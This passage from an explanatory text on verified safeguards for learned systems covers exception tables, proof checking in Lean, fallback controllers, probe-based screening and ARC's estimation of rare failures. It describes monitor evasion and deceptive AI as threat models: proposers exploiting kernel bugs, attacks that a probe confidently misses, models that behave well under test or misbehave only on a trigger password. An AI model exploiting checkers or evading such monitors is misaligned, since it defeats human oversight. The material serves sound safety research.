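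The guarantee also holds only at the grid points. The directions in the HCAS grid are 9 degrees apart, so an intruder 20,000 feet away can be almost 1,600 feet to one side of the position that the system looks up. An earlier Safety Net, which Damour and colleagues built in 2021, also covered the space between grid points. According to Christensen and colleagues, the designers divided the states into 304,000 boxes and used a verification program to try to prove that the network's advisories agreed with the table throughout each box. They used a fast, approximate method first, then exact solvers such as Reluplex for the boxes it could not decide. They put any box without a proof into the exceptions table, which took more memory but did not reduce safety.

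Damour and colleagues proved that guarantee for every real-valued state in the boxes, but only for one pair of speeds and one value of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Their networks took up 122 to 218 megabytes, while the exceptions needed at most 162 kilobytes.

Both versions guarantee agreement with the table, but the table itself allowed near collisions in simulation. Julian and Kochenderfer needed a separate closed-loop analysis to show that their two systems keep aircraft apart.

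### A backup filter for a learned blocklist

Storing exceptions also works for lists, such as a blocklist of dangerous web addresses. A *Bloom filter* tests whether an address is on the list without storing the addresses. It is a row of bits that all start at zero. For each listed address, the program uses k fixed formulas to calculate k positions in the row and sets the bits there to one. To test an address, the program calculates its k positions and reports "listed" if all of those bits are one.

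A listed address always passes this test, because its bits were set to one and nothing resets them. An unlisted address passes only if other addresses have set all its bits. *Algorithms with Predictions* (2020) gives the probability of this as ρᵏ, where ρ is the share of bits set to one. If "listed" means unsafe, a Bloom filter never misses an unsafe address and has a known rate of false alarms.

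In *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (2018), Kraska and colleagues proposed putting a network in front of the filter. The network gives each address y a score f(y), which is high if the address resembles those on the list. Mitzenmacher (2018), in *Optimizing Learned Bloom Filters by Sandwiching*, states the rule for a threshold τ:

report "listed" if f(y) ≥ τ, or if f(y) < τ and the backup filter reports "listed"

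The backup filter holds every listed address that scores below τ. Nothing on the list can get through, however bad the network is.

The saving comes from the smaller backup filter. For a false-alarm rate of p, a well-designed Bloom filter needs about 1.44 · log₂(1/p) bits per address, so a filter for a list of a million addresses with a rate of 1 percent takes up 1.2 megabytes. Suppose a network recognises half of the list and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of other addresses. A backup filter for the remaining 500,000 with the same false-alarm rate takes up 0.69 megabytes, and the combined rate is again about 1 percent. The network is worth using only if it is smaller than the 0.51 megabytes saved.

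Distribution shift can still raise the number of false alarms. *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters and Related Structures* (2018) points out that a learned filter's performance, unlike an ordinary filter's, depends on which queries people make. If users start visiting many harmless addresses that resemble the listed ones, the network will flag more of them. The guarantee against false safes still holds after the shift because it comes from the backup filter. But it covers only the list, so an unlisted dangerous address can still pass. If developers retrain the network, they have to rebuild the backup, because the new network will miss different addresses.

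Mitzenmacher's *sandwiched* filter adds another small Bloom filter in front of the network, which removes many unlisted addresses before the network can wrongly flag them. The backup filter can then let more through and so be smaller. *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching* (2019) extends the design to lists in which each item has a value, such as the right advisory for a state. A Bloom filter picks out the items for which the network returns a wrong value, and a backup structure supplies the right one. This is nearly a Safety Net, except that unlisted items may get wrong values. In a collision-avoidance table, every grid state is on the list.

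### Proposals from a network, verdicts from a proof checker

Nobody can check every possible mathematical proof or computer program. But when an answer is much easier to check than to find, users can have a network generate candidates, run an exact check on each one, and accept only those that pass.

A prominent example from mathematics is OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 problems, reported in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45 percent came with code in Lean, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the blog Xena. Lean is a language for writing proofs in steps so small that a program called the *kernel* can check each one mechanically.

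One of the proofs with Lean code settled the Unique Games Conjecture. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), the conjecture is roughly that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation is good enough. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and its central construction bizarre. Almost nobody had understood the proof at that point, but the kernel's check does not depend on anyone understanding it.

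OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript. None of the three had Lean code.

A sound checker also removes the danger of searching through many proposals. If every plan in the earlier example had to come with a proof of safety, no unsafe plan would pass, whether the planner tried a hundred or a billion. A weak network makes the search longer or leaves it without an answer. Failing to find a proof does not show that a plan is unsafe, so the system still needs a fallback for when it finds none.

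Checking a formal proof takes little computation. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that one kernel checks all of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, in about 100 seconds. Writing the proof is much more work. In September 2026, AI agents at Anthropic took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about 13 million lines of code. By November the same job took 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

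The checker must be free of errors, because a powerful proposer may find them. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that Lean's kernel accepted the disproof only because of a bug in the kernel. The same bug allowed a proof of a contradiction. The disproof also passed a week-old version of an independently written checker, which had an unrelated bug. The developers fixed Lean's kernel within an hour of the report.

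Lean now comes with four additional kernels. One has a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided the set theory the proof relies on is consistent. Another is a translation of that kernel into a different programming language, which protects against errors in Lean's own compiler. A cautious user can run several kernels, and a false proof would have to get past all of them.

No kernel can determine whether a formal statement means what people intended. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrates this with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean gives 0 whenever the result would be negative. If someone writes the condition "p + q equals n" as "p + q minus n equals 0", the primes 3 and 3 satisfy it for every even n from 6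 upwards, including 20, because 6 − 20 counts as 0. Karazoupis wrote a misleading version of this kind, and six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, since it did prove the statement as written.

A formal proof can also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found such a mismatch in OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. If the formal statement is the intended one, the theorem is still proved, but the Lean check provides no assurance about the written argument. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This result is about all possible texts, but in a particular case a mathematician can compare a short formal statement and its definitions with the intended claim, which is far less work than reading millions of lines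 of proof.

Some safety properties are much harder to state correctly than others. "These two aircraft stay at least five miles apart" is easy to write formally, given a model of how they move. "This program contains no back door" first requires a definition of a back door, and a proposer that searches hard enough may find a program with a back door that the definition doesn't cover.

### A learned controller with a proven fallback

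A robot or vehicle often has to act before each action can be proved safe. It can use a learned controller and keep a simpler controller that engineers have proved safe as a *fallback*. A switching rule determines which controller is used. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes this arrangement, called the *Simplex architecture*.

Let R be a set of safe states in which the fallback can keep the system indefinitely. At every step, the rule allows the learned controller's action only if every state that could result from it is in R. Otherwise the fallback acts. If the system starts in R, it stays there, because both an approved action and the fallback's action lead to a state in R. This holds for any learned controller, even one that chooses its actions at random or is controlled by an attacker.

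The proof depends on the switching rule, which must account for motion between decisions. A car driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second, with a fallback that brakes at 5 metres per second squared, needs v²/2b = 20²/10 = 40 metres to stop. Suppose the system switches to the fallback when the wall is 40 metres away or less, but makes a decision only every half second, and the learned controller can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. If the wall is 41 metres away, the rule lets the learned controller continue. Half a second later, the car is doing 21.5 metres per second and needs 46 metres to stop, but only about 31 are left. Although the fallback brakes correctly, the car hits the wall at more than 12 metres per second.

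A sound rule has to allow for the worst the learned controller can do before the next decision. In this example, it has to switch whenever the wall is less than about 57 metres away, unless it can confirm that the proposed action is gentler than that worst case. It also needs a correct model. If a wet road halves the braking force, the stopping distance from 21.5 metres per second is 92 metres, and the proof no longer applies.

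An estimator that replaces the rule could, like the DeepReach safety filter, leave the ordinary controller running for too long, however good the fallback is. A rule that only errs by switching too early is sound, and its errors reduce only performance.

*Shielding* applies the same principle to systems with a finite number of states. Before the system runs, a program computes which actions in each state cannot force a later violation, using the same kind of backward recursion as Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. At runtime, the shield blocks every other action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) applied this to reinforcement learning. A shield can also operate during training, so the learner never has to try a forbidden action to find out that it is bad.

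The shield often needs far less information than the controller. Suppose a warehouse robot navigates by camera and must never run out of power away from its charger. Every step, including waiting, uses one unit of charge. The shield needs only the battery level and the number of steps to the charger, so if each has 100 possible values, its table has 10,000 entries. If the robot is 12 steps away with 13 units left, the shield blocks a step away from the charger, which would leave it 13 steps away with 12 units. The shield allows the robot to wait, but after that it allows only a step towards the charger. It doesn't use the camera images, which are too numerous to list. But if the robot uses a network to estimate its position, an error in that estimate can make the shield approve an unsafe action.

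These designs reduce performance. Near the edge of R, the fallback may take over repeatedly, and the robot may never finish its task. A better fallback makes R larger and gives the learned controller more freedom, but it is usually harder to prove safe.

Some systems have no safe fallback. An aircraft, for example, cannot stop in the air the way a car can stop by the roadside. A chatbot's refusal to answer is safe when someone asks for help with a cyberattack, but may not be when someone asks whether to go to hospital. An AI agent that stops halfway through moving a company's data may leave the records in a worse state than if it had finished or never started.

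### Sending only doubtful cases to the expensive check

A two-stage screen runs a low-compute estimator on every case and a high-compute check only on the cases the estimator does not clear. Gemini's activation probes work with a language model in a similar way.

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. The expensive check costs one cent per request, misses 5 percent of the harmful requests it checks and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. The probe costs a ten-thousandth as much. It forwards 90 percent of the harmful requests and 2 percent of the harmless ones to the expensive check, and clears the rest.

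The expensive check then sees 900 + 19,980 = 20,880 requests, so the total cost is about $210 a day, compared with $10,000 for checking everything. If the probe misses a share m₁ of the harmful requests and the expensive check misses a share m₂ of those it receives, the combined miss rate is

m₁ + (1 − m₁) · m₂ = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14.5 percent

or 145 harmful requests a day. The expensive check alone would miss 50. The screen does better on false alarms, because both stages have to make the same mistake. Only 2 percent × 1 percent of harmless requests, or about 200 a day, are blocked, compared with 9,990 for the expensive check alone.

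No improvement to the second stage can bring the miss rate below m₁. Even an exact check would miss 100 harmful requests a day, because the probe would already have cleared them. To lower m₁, the developer can make the probe clear fewer requests, which sends more of them to the second stage. The next table illustrates this trade-off with invented figures.

| Harmless requests sent on | Harmful requests cleared by the probe | Harmful requests missed in total | Daily cost |
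|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 145 | $210 |
| 10% | 50 | 98 | $1,010 |
| 50% | 10 | 60 | $5,006 |
| 100% (no probe) | – | 50 | $10,000 |

These figures assume that the probe gives fairly doubtful scores to most of the requests it misses. But it may be confidently wrong, as with the attack hidden in harmless code, which scored almost the same as the code alone. A threshold low enough to send that attack for re-examination would also send nearly every long prompt. KataGo's value network was similarly confident of winning games that KataGo was about to lose. The screen saves money by not re-examining requests that the probe scores confidently, so an attacker will look for requests that it confidently misses.

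The operator may not notice these misses. An audit of only the requests that reached the expensive check would find 45 misses out of 900, or 5 percent, when the true rate is 14.5 percent. To find the other 100 misses, the operator has to run the expensive check on some requests that the probe cleared. Checking a random 1 percent of those requests would cost about $98 a day and find, on average, at most one of the 100.

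A two-stage screen can be sound if its first stage never clears an unsafe case. In the Safety Net of Damour and colleagues, the fast verification method never confirmed a box wrongly, and only the boxes it left undecided needed the slower solvers. If engineers can prove that an estimate is never more than ε too high, they can clear every case whose estimate is more than ε above the safety threshold and send the rest to the exact check. Conformal thresholds provide such a margin only for most inputs, and only if the inputs come from the same source as the calibration data.

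### What each design needs

| Design | What it needs | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored exceptions | A finite set of inputs and the exact answer for each | Agreement with the exact check on every input in the set | A full sweep, and memory for the errors |
| Proposals and a checker | Cheap verification and the right formal statement | No false safes among accepted proposals | Long searches that may find nothing |
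| Proven fallback | A safe default, a correct model and a sound switching rule | Safety over time, whatever the learned controller does | Lost performance |
| Two-stage screen | Confidence scores that are reliable when high | None for the cases that the estimator clears | Missed cases, plus the second check |

Designers can combine these methods. A robot could accept a learned plan only with a proof of safety and otherwise switch to a fallback, which also gives it something to do when the search for a proof fails. The sweep for a Safety Net is done once, so it suits systems that run unchanged for years, whereas a fallback can protect a controller that developers retrain every week.

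Because of these requirements, the strongest designs are common in control problems but rare for language models. A chatbot can receive far too many different requests to check them all in advance, "harmful" has no formal definition that a checker could use, and refusing is only sometimes safe. Developers can still build a two-stage screen, which can run without meeting these requirements. But it is safe only if the estimator's confidence scores are reliable, and tests of Gemini's probes on long prompts showed that they can be unreliable.

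## Estimating failures too rare to observe

In the example, the probe clears 100 harmful requests a day, so an operator who checks a random sample of cleared requests will eventually learn how many harmful ones get through. Random checks are far less informative about the probability of a failure that happens once in a hundred million requests, because most tests end without a single example.

### What a clean test record shows

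Lin and Bansal's simplest sample-size formula also shows how much a clean test record is worth. Let p be the chance that an independent trial fails. Setting the chance of passing all n trials to 5 percent, a much looser limit than theirs, gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Under the *rule of three*, a tester who sees no failures in n trials can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure show only that the rate is probably below 0.3 percent.

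A forum post, *Risks from Approximate Value Learning*, gives an example in which this matters. A robot has learned human values well enough to fold towels, but in every second of operation there is a one in 100 million chance that it decides to take over the world. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the robot passes a year of testing with probability

(1 − 10⁻⁸)^31,500,000 ≈ e^−0.315 ≈ 73 percent

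The robot's average time to disaster is 100 million seconds, or about three years. If the manufacturer sells 1,000 of these robots, the average time until the first disaster is 28 hours.

By the rule of three, the clean year shows only that disasters are probably at least four months apart on average. To show that the rate is below one disaster per 100 million seconds, the manufacturer would need 300 million clean seconds, or nine and a half years. A robot exactly at that limit would pass the test 5 percent of the time, and even a robot ten times safer would fail about a quarter of the time. Running 1,000 robots in parallel would shorten the test to three and a half days, but it would miss any failure that takes months of operation to develop. The calculation also assumes that the robot behaves the same way in tests as in service.

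### Letting a predictor choose the tests

Testers can do better than random testing if they have some idea of where failures occur. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict how likely an agent is to fail from a given starting condition, and used it to choose which tests to run. They tested a simulated racing car, which fails if it hits a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which fails if it falls over. One of their humanoids fell once in 110,000 episodes (runs from start to finish). It was trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, and the same number of random tests would have had less than a 95 percent chance of producing a fall.

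Simply counting failures in the chosen tests would exaggerate the risk, since the tests are harder than normal operation. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each failure a weight, as the correction for distribution shift did for each labelled example. Let p(x) be the probability of starting condition x in normal operation, q(x) its probability in the tests, and f*(x) the true chance of failure from x. If a failure from x counts as p(x)/q(x) failures, the average result per test is

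Σ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · f*(x) = Σ p(x) · f*(x)

The right-hand side is the true failure rate. The predictor affects only q, which cancels, so the estimate is unbiased even if the predictor is wrong. This requires q(x) to be above zero wherever a failure can happen in normal operation. If the predictor completely rules out a condition in which the agent can fail, the estimate will be too low.

In practice, with f(x) as the predicted chance of failure, the procedure is as follows.

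1. Draw a starting condition x at random, as in normal operation.
2. Keep it with probability √f(x). Otherwise discard it and draw again.
3. Run the agent from x. If it fails, add 1/√f(x) to a running total.
4. After the last run, divide the total by the number of runs and multiply by the average of √f over a large number of ordinary starting conditions. This average needs only the predictor, so it takes little computation.

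The square root gives the least variable estimate when f is exact. Multiplying all the predictions by a constant has no effect, so the predictor only has to learn how risky conditions are relative to one another. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained it on earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which fail much more often. They assumed that the finished agent fails in similar ways.

An unbiased estimate can still be useless. As an invented example, suppose the true failure rate is one in 100,000 and the predictor identifies 1 percent of starting conditions as hard. The tester runs 10,000 tests, half from the hard conditions and half from the rest. A failure in a hard condition then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and any other failure has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98.

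- If all the failures are in the hard conditions, the tests find five on average. The estimate is then 5 × 0.02/10,000, which is exactly one in 100,000. Random testing would most likely have found none.
- If the predictor is wrong and all the failures are elsewhere, about 95 percent of such test series find nothing and return an estimate of zero. Most of the others find one failure and return an estimate about 20 times too high.

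In the second case, the average over many test series is still correct, but a developer runs only one series. Keeping half of the tests random limits the loss to a factor of two compared with fully random testing. Uesato and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard, running a random estimator alongside the guided one.

The measured reductions in episodes were large. The table gives the number of episodes needed to find a first failure (the median over five agents) and to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 percent reliability.

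| Task | Random testing | Guided testing | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a failure, car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find a failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the rate, car | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The gains were smaller for estimating the failure rate than for finding a failure, because estimating the rate requires tests of every important kind of failure, while finding a failure requires only one weak point. The gain was also smaller when measured in hours rather than episodes. Random testing took 77 hours to find a fall. Testing with the predictor took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, so the overall speed-up was 61 times.

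The method also helped choose between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 never failed in random testing, so random testing could not rank them. The version chosen with guided testing was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen with random testing.

Uesato and colleagues could confirm their estimates because they also ran the humanoid for 20 million random episodes. Without a comparison like this, it is hard to notice when a predictor misses some kinds of failure, because the tests would give a low and apparently precise estimate based only on the failures they did find.

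### Forecasts from near misses

Before releasing a chatbot, its developer may have a few thousand test requests, while the public will send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from the small set what will happen in the large one. They used the fact that a chatbot's responses are partly random, so each request has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A request with a probability of one in 10,000 will almost certainly look safe in a single test, but even tiny probabilities add up over many requests or an attacker's repeated attempts.

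The forecast depends on how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of requests. Extreme value theory shows that, for a wide class of distributions, the largest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assumed one of these, the Gumbel pattern, for the score −ln(−ln p), where p is the elicitation probability. They plotted the ten highest scores in the test set against the logarithm of n, fitted a straight line, and extended it to larger n. Here a request in the top 1/n of the distribution stands for the worst of about n requests.

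A straight line on this scale means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor whenever n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and shrinking it by a third again at each step gives a forecast of 10^−2.67 (about one in 460) for the worst request in 10,000 and 10^−1.78 (about one in 60) for the worst in 100,000.

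They tested this on automatically generated requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate without generating any responses.

| | Gumbel forecast | Simpler forecast (log-normal) |
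|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts below the true value | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. The Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method did better in a smaller but more realistic test that counted how often full responses contained key information, with an average error of a factor of about 1.5. In 75 percent of cases there, the forecasts were right about whether any request would succeed more than half the time.

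The forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 test requests to a billion would require six. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend that far but did not test this. They also assumed that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, which would not hold if attackers adapt.

More basically, the method depends on the worst requests being more extreme versions of ones already in the test set. If a chatbot misbehaves only when a request contains a particular password, every request without the password may have an elicitation probability near zero, and the ten highest scores in a test set without the password would not reveal the problem.

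### The presumption of independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, is trying to estimate such risks from a network's weights, without first finding an input that causes a failure. Its approach builds on a kind of reasoning that mathematicians often use when they cannot prove something. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe its main ingredient. If there are estimates for the probabilities of A and B but no information about how the two are related, the *presumption of independence* is to take

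P(A and B) ≈ P(A) · P(B)

and to revise the estimate if a connection turns up. A *heuristic argument* combines this default with ordinary valid deductions.

ARC illustrates the idea with logical formulas. Suppose a formula has 20 variables, each true or false, and 80 randomly chosen clauses. Each clause names three different variables, some of them negated, as in "x₁ or not x₃ or x₄", and is false for only one of the eight possible settings of its three variables. A random setting of all the variables therefore satisfies a given clause with probability 7/8. If the clauses were independent, the expected number of settings that satisfy all 80 would be

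2²⁰ × (7/8)⁸⁰ ≈ 24

This is exactly the average over all random formulas of this kind, but a particular formula may have no solutions. For instance, eight of its clauses might cover the same three variables with every combination of negations, so every setting violates one of them.

New information can also raise the estimate. Suppose someone notices that x₁ appears in 20 of the clauses and is never negated. Setting x₁ to true satisfies all 20 and leaves 60 clauses on 19 variables, with about 2¹⁹ × (7/8)⁶⁰ ≈ 174 solutions. Setting it to false adds less than one solution to the estimate. The estimate rises from 24 to about 174, although the formula has not changed.

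A proof does not have this weakness, because once a checker has accepted a proof that a formula has no solutions, no later observation about the clauses can overturn it. But the checker gives no answer until someone finds a proof, whereas a heuristic estimator always gives a best guess. Christiano and colleagues use prime numbers to show how wrong a confident guess can be. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent suggests that there are infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 2, which most mathematicians believe. The same argument suggests that there are infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

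More arguments can make an estimate worse. If A, B and C are each equally likely to be 1 or −1, the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 changes the guess to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the new guess is further off. Someone who chooses which true facts to point out can therefore make the estimate worse on purpose. Christiano and colleagues list six properties a reasonable estimator should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, and they knew of no estimator with all six.

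### From formulas to networks

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* applies this reasoning to catastrophes. Suppose a detector classifies an action as catastrophic only if 20 features of the network are active at once, and each is active on 1 percent of inputs. If we presume the features are independent, the estimated probability is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. But if one hidden cause activates all 20 features together, the true probability is 1 in 100. The estimate then understates the risk by 38 orders of magnitude, so its accuracy depends on how thoroughly we search for connections between the features.

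A method that works through the network one layer at a time can easily miss some connections. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x) and passes on both x and the result. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results agree. They always agree, but a method that cannot analyze h treats them as independent coin flips and estimates that the output is 1 with probability one half.

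Accurate estimates for every possible network are almost certainly out of reach, since the general problem is NP-hard and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem. The Alignment Research Center's current goal is more modest. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) introduced the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that some estimator that works from a network's structure can always do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. The average-case version requires this only on average over networks with random weights.

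The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls such estimators *mechanistic*. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of its researchers explains that a mechanistic estimator never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour seen so far. Suppose we want to estimate what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors, and 520 of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers do. Sampling gives an estimate of 52 percent. A mechanistic estimator starts from 50 percent, since there is no apparent reason for either outcome to be more common, and corrects only for the 1,000 numbers checked, which gives 50.000002 percent.

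The mechanistic estimate is much better here because the true share is very close to half. If the starting assumption is wrong, a random sample would soon reveal it, but the mechanistic estimate would hardly change until someone supplied an argument. ARC accepts this limitation because a deceptive AI system might behave well on every test input, in which case sampling would also be misleading.

### Rare words from small language models

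A first test on language models used a much simpler event than a catastrophe. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked how often a model's top choice for the next token is one particular token when inputs are drawn at random from a specified distribution. In later experiments of this kind, the probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion.

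One group of methods uses importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the token. Another uses *activations*, the numbers inside the network just before it chooses a token. It splits each recorded set of activations into the part that favours the token and the remainder, then combines each of these parts with every remainder. This turns 10,000 recorded inputs into 100 million artificial cases, but it assumes the two parts are independent. At the time of its report on tail risk, the Alignment Research Center had not managed to beat importance sampling with methods that don't search for inputs.

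Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found weaknesses in both groups of methods. For the rarest tokens, the input search often found nothing and returned zero. The recombination method tended to overestimate, which they attribute to dependence between the two parts. They proposed a third method that estimates the probability in stages. Each stage keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token and makes altered copies of them, and the next stage applies a stricter threshold. If a tenth of the cases pass at each of nine stages, the estimate is 10⁻⁹. The altered copies follow a fitted model of normal activations, so errors in that model bias the estimate.

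The new method did better than recombination in the one- and four-layer transformers when over- and underestimates counted about equally, and the two methods nearly tied in the two-layer transformer. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination could do better because its errors were mostly overestimates. Parulekar and Liu therefore recommend choosing the estimator according to which error is worse. They also point out that Wu and Hilton's earlier comparisons adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have in practice. Wu and Hilton made this adjustment because the usual score was infinite for an estimate of zero.

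### Beating sampling on random networks

In May 2026, ARC published its clearest success so far. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. An MLP is a plain network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next.

A single unit shows why sampling can be wasteful. If the unit outputs max(0, z), where z is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this by sampling to within a typical error of 0.001 would take about 340,000 samples. For a whole network, the method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the average of every unit and how the units vary together. It can also track higher *cumulants*, which describe how a distribution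 differs from a normal distribution. Each extra order of cumulants improves accuracy in wide networks but requires much more computation.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed depth and high enough accuracy, their method's advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the width of the network. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used the usual max(0, z). In networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had about 1/1,000 of the mean squared error of sampling for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, their error was 10 to 100 times smaller than that of sampling. With eight, the most detailed version was worse than sampling.

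The gain matters most for safety when the event is rare. If N samples are used to estimate a probability p, the typical error relative to p is about 1/√(Np). Once p falls below 1/N, this error exceeds 100 percent, so sampling does worse than always guessing zero. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples take, the new method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error of less than 30 percent. Sampling would have had an error of about 1,000 percent. The method outperformed every alternative tested for probabilities down to nearly one in 57 million.

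These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In the current software, other steps take most of the running time, although Wu and colleagues expect better programming would fix this.

### Doubts about trained networks

Training is a much greater obstacle than depth. The estimator assumes that a network's weights are unrelated, which is true by construction in a random network. Training adjusts the weights together to produce useful behaviour, so it creates the kind of relationships that the estimator assumes are absent. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network eight units wide to imitate a random network 16 units wide. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with samples. They suggest that the estimates became worse as the network became less random.

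The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd are running a public contest to improve estimates for random networks, a simpler problem than estimation for trained ones. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* lists a total prize pool of at least $100,000. The contest page on AIcrowd says that present methods break down as depth grows and calls the same task for trained networks "remarkably hard".

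For trained networks, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to watch the training process, record each piece of structure as it forms, and give this record to the estimator as advice. The finished weights alone might not be enough, because most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. But ARC's researcher concedes that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that it has spent very little time on real-world inputs, which have no simple formula.

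Even a good estimator would need a definition of catastrophe. ARC's default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system examine each action, and the estimate would leave out any catastrophe that this system cannot recognise. Developers would also want to train models to lower the estimated risk, but this training would favour models that exploit the estimator's errors, as happens with reward models.

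Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that every behaviour of a network very likely has an explanation of the kind ARC is looking for. But he thinks the chance that such explanations are practical to find is less than 50 percent. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

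## When nobody has computed the true quantity

ARC is trying to estimate how often a network fails, which enough test runs could in principle show. No amount of testing would show what a large team of careful experts would conclude about a transit plan after a century of work, or what everyone affected by a decision would agree to after a fair negotiation. Some proposals for safe AI use ideals like these as the exact check, although nobody has ever carried them out.

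Developers can still measure how far an estimator departs from its training labels, but not how far the labels depart from the true quantity. Many safeguards cannot work without exact answers. Conformal calibration needs them for a sample of inputs, and a Safety Net needs a complete table of them. Without exact answers, both methods would only bring the estimator closer to the labels, including their errors.

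### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to train a system on questions too hard for any person to judge. One of their examples is which of two designs for a public transit system is better. Their method is called *iterated amplification*, or iterated distillation and amplification, where *distillation* means training a fast model to imitate a slower process. One round goes as follows.

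1. A human overseer splits the question into parts, such as how useful each design is, what it would cost and what could go wrong with it.
2. Separate copies of the current model X answer the parts, and the overseer combines their answers into a verdict.
3. A second network, H′, learns from records of such sessions which subquestions the overseer asks and how the overseer combines the answers.
4. H′ and copies of X work through many more questions without the overseer.
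5. X learns to give the resulting verdicts directly, in a single step. The next round uses this improved X.

At first X answers at random and doesn't help the overseer. X then learns to answer the questions that the overseer can answer alone, then those that split into such questions, and so on. If every question splits into three, the tenth round of splitting produces 3¹⁰ = 59,049 questions. The ideal verdict is the one that an enormous team of copies of the overseer would reach, with each copy working on a small piece. The trained model is meant to approximate that verdict, although the team never exists.

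AlphaZero learns similarly, from a search that its own network guides, but the rules of chess determine who won each game. In iterated amplification, the only standard for a good answer is how the overseer combines the parts.

### A thousand answers that all have to be right

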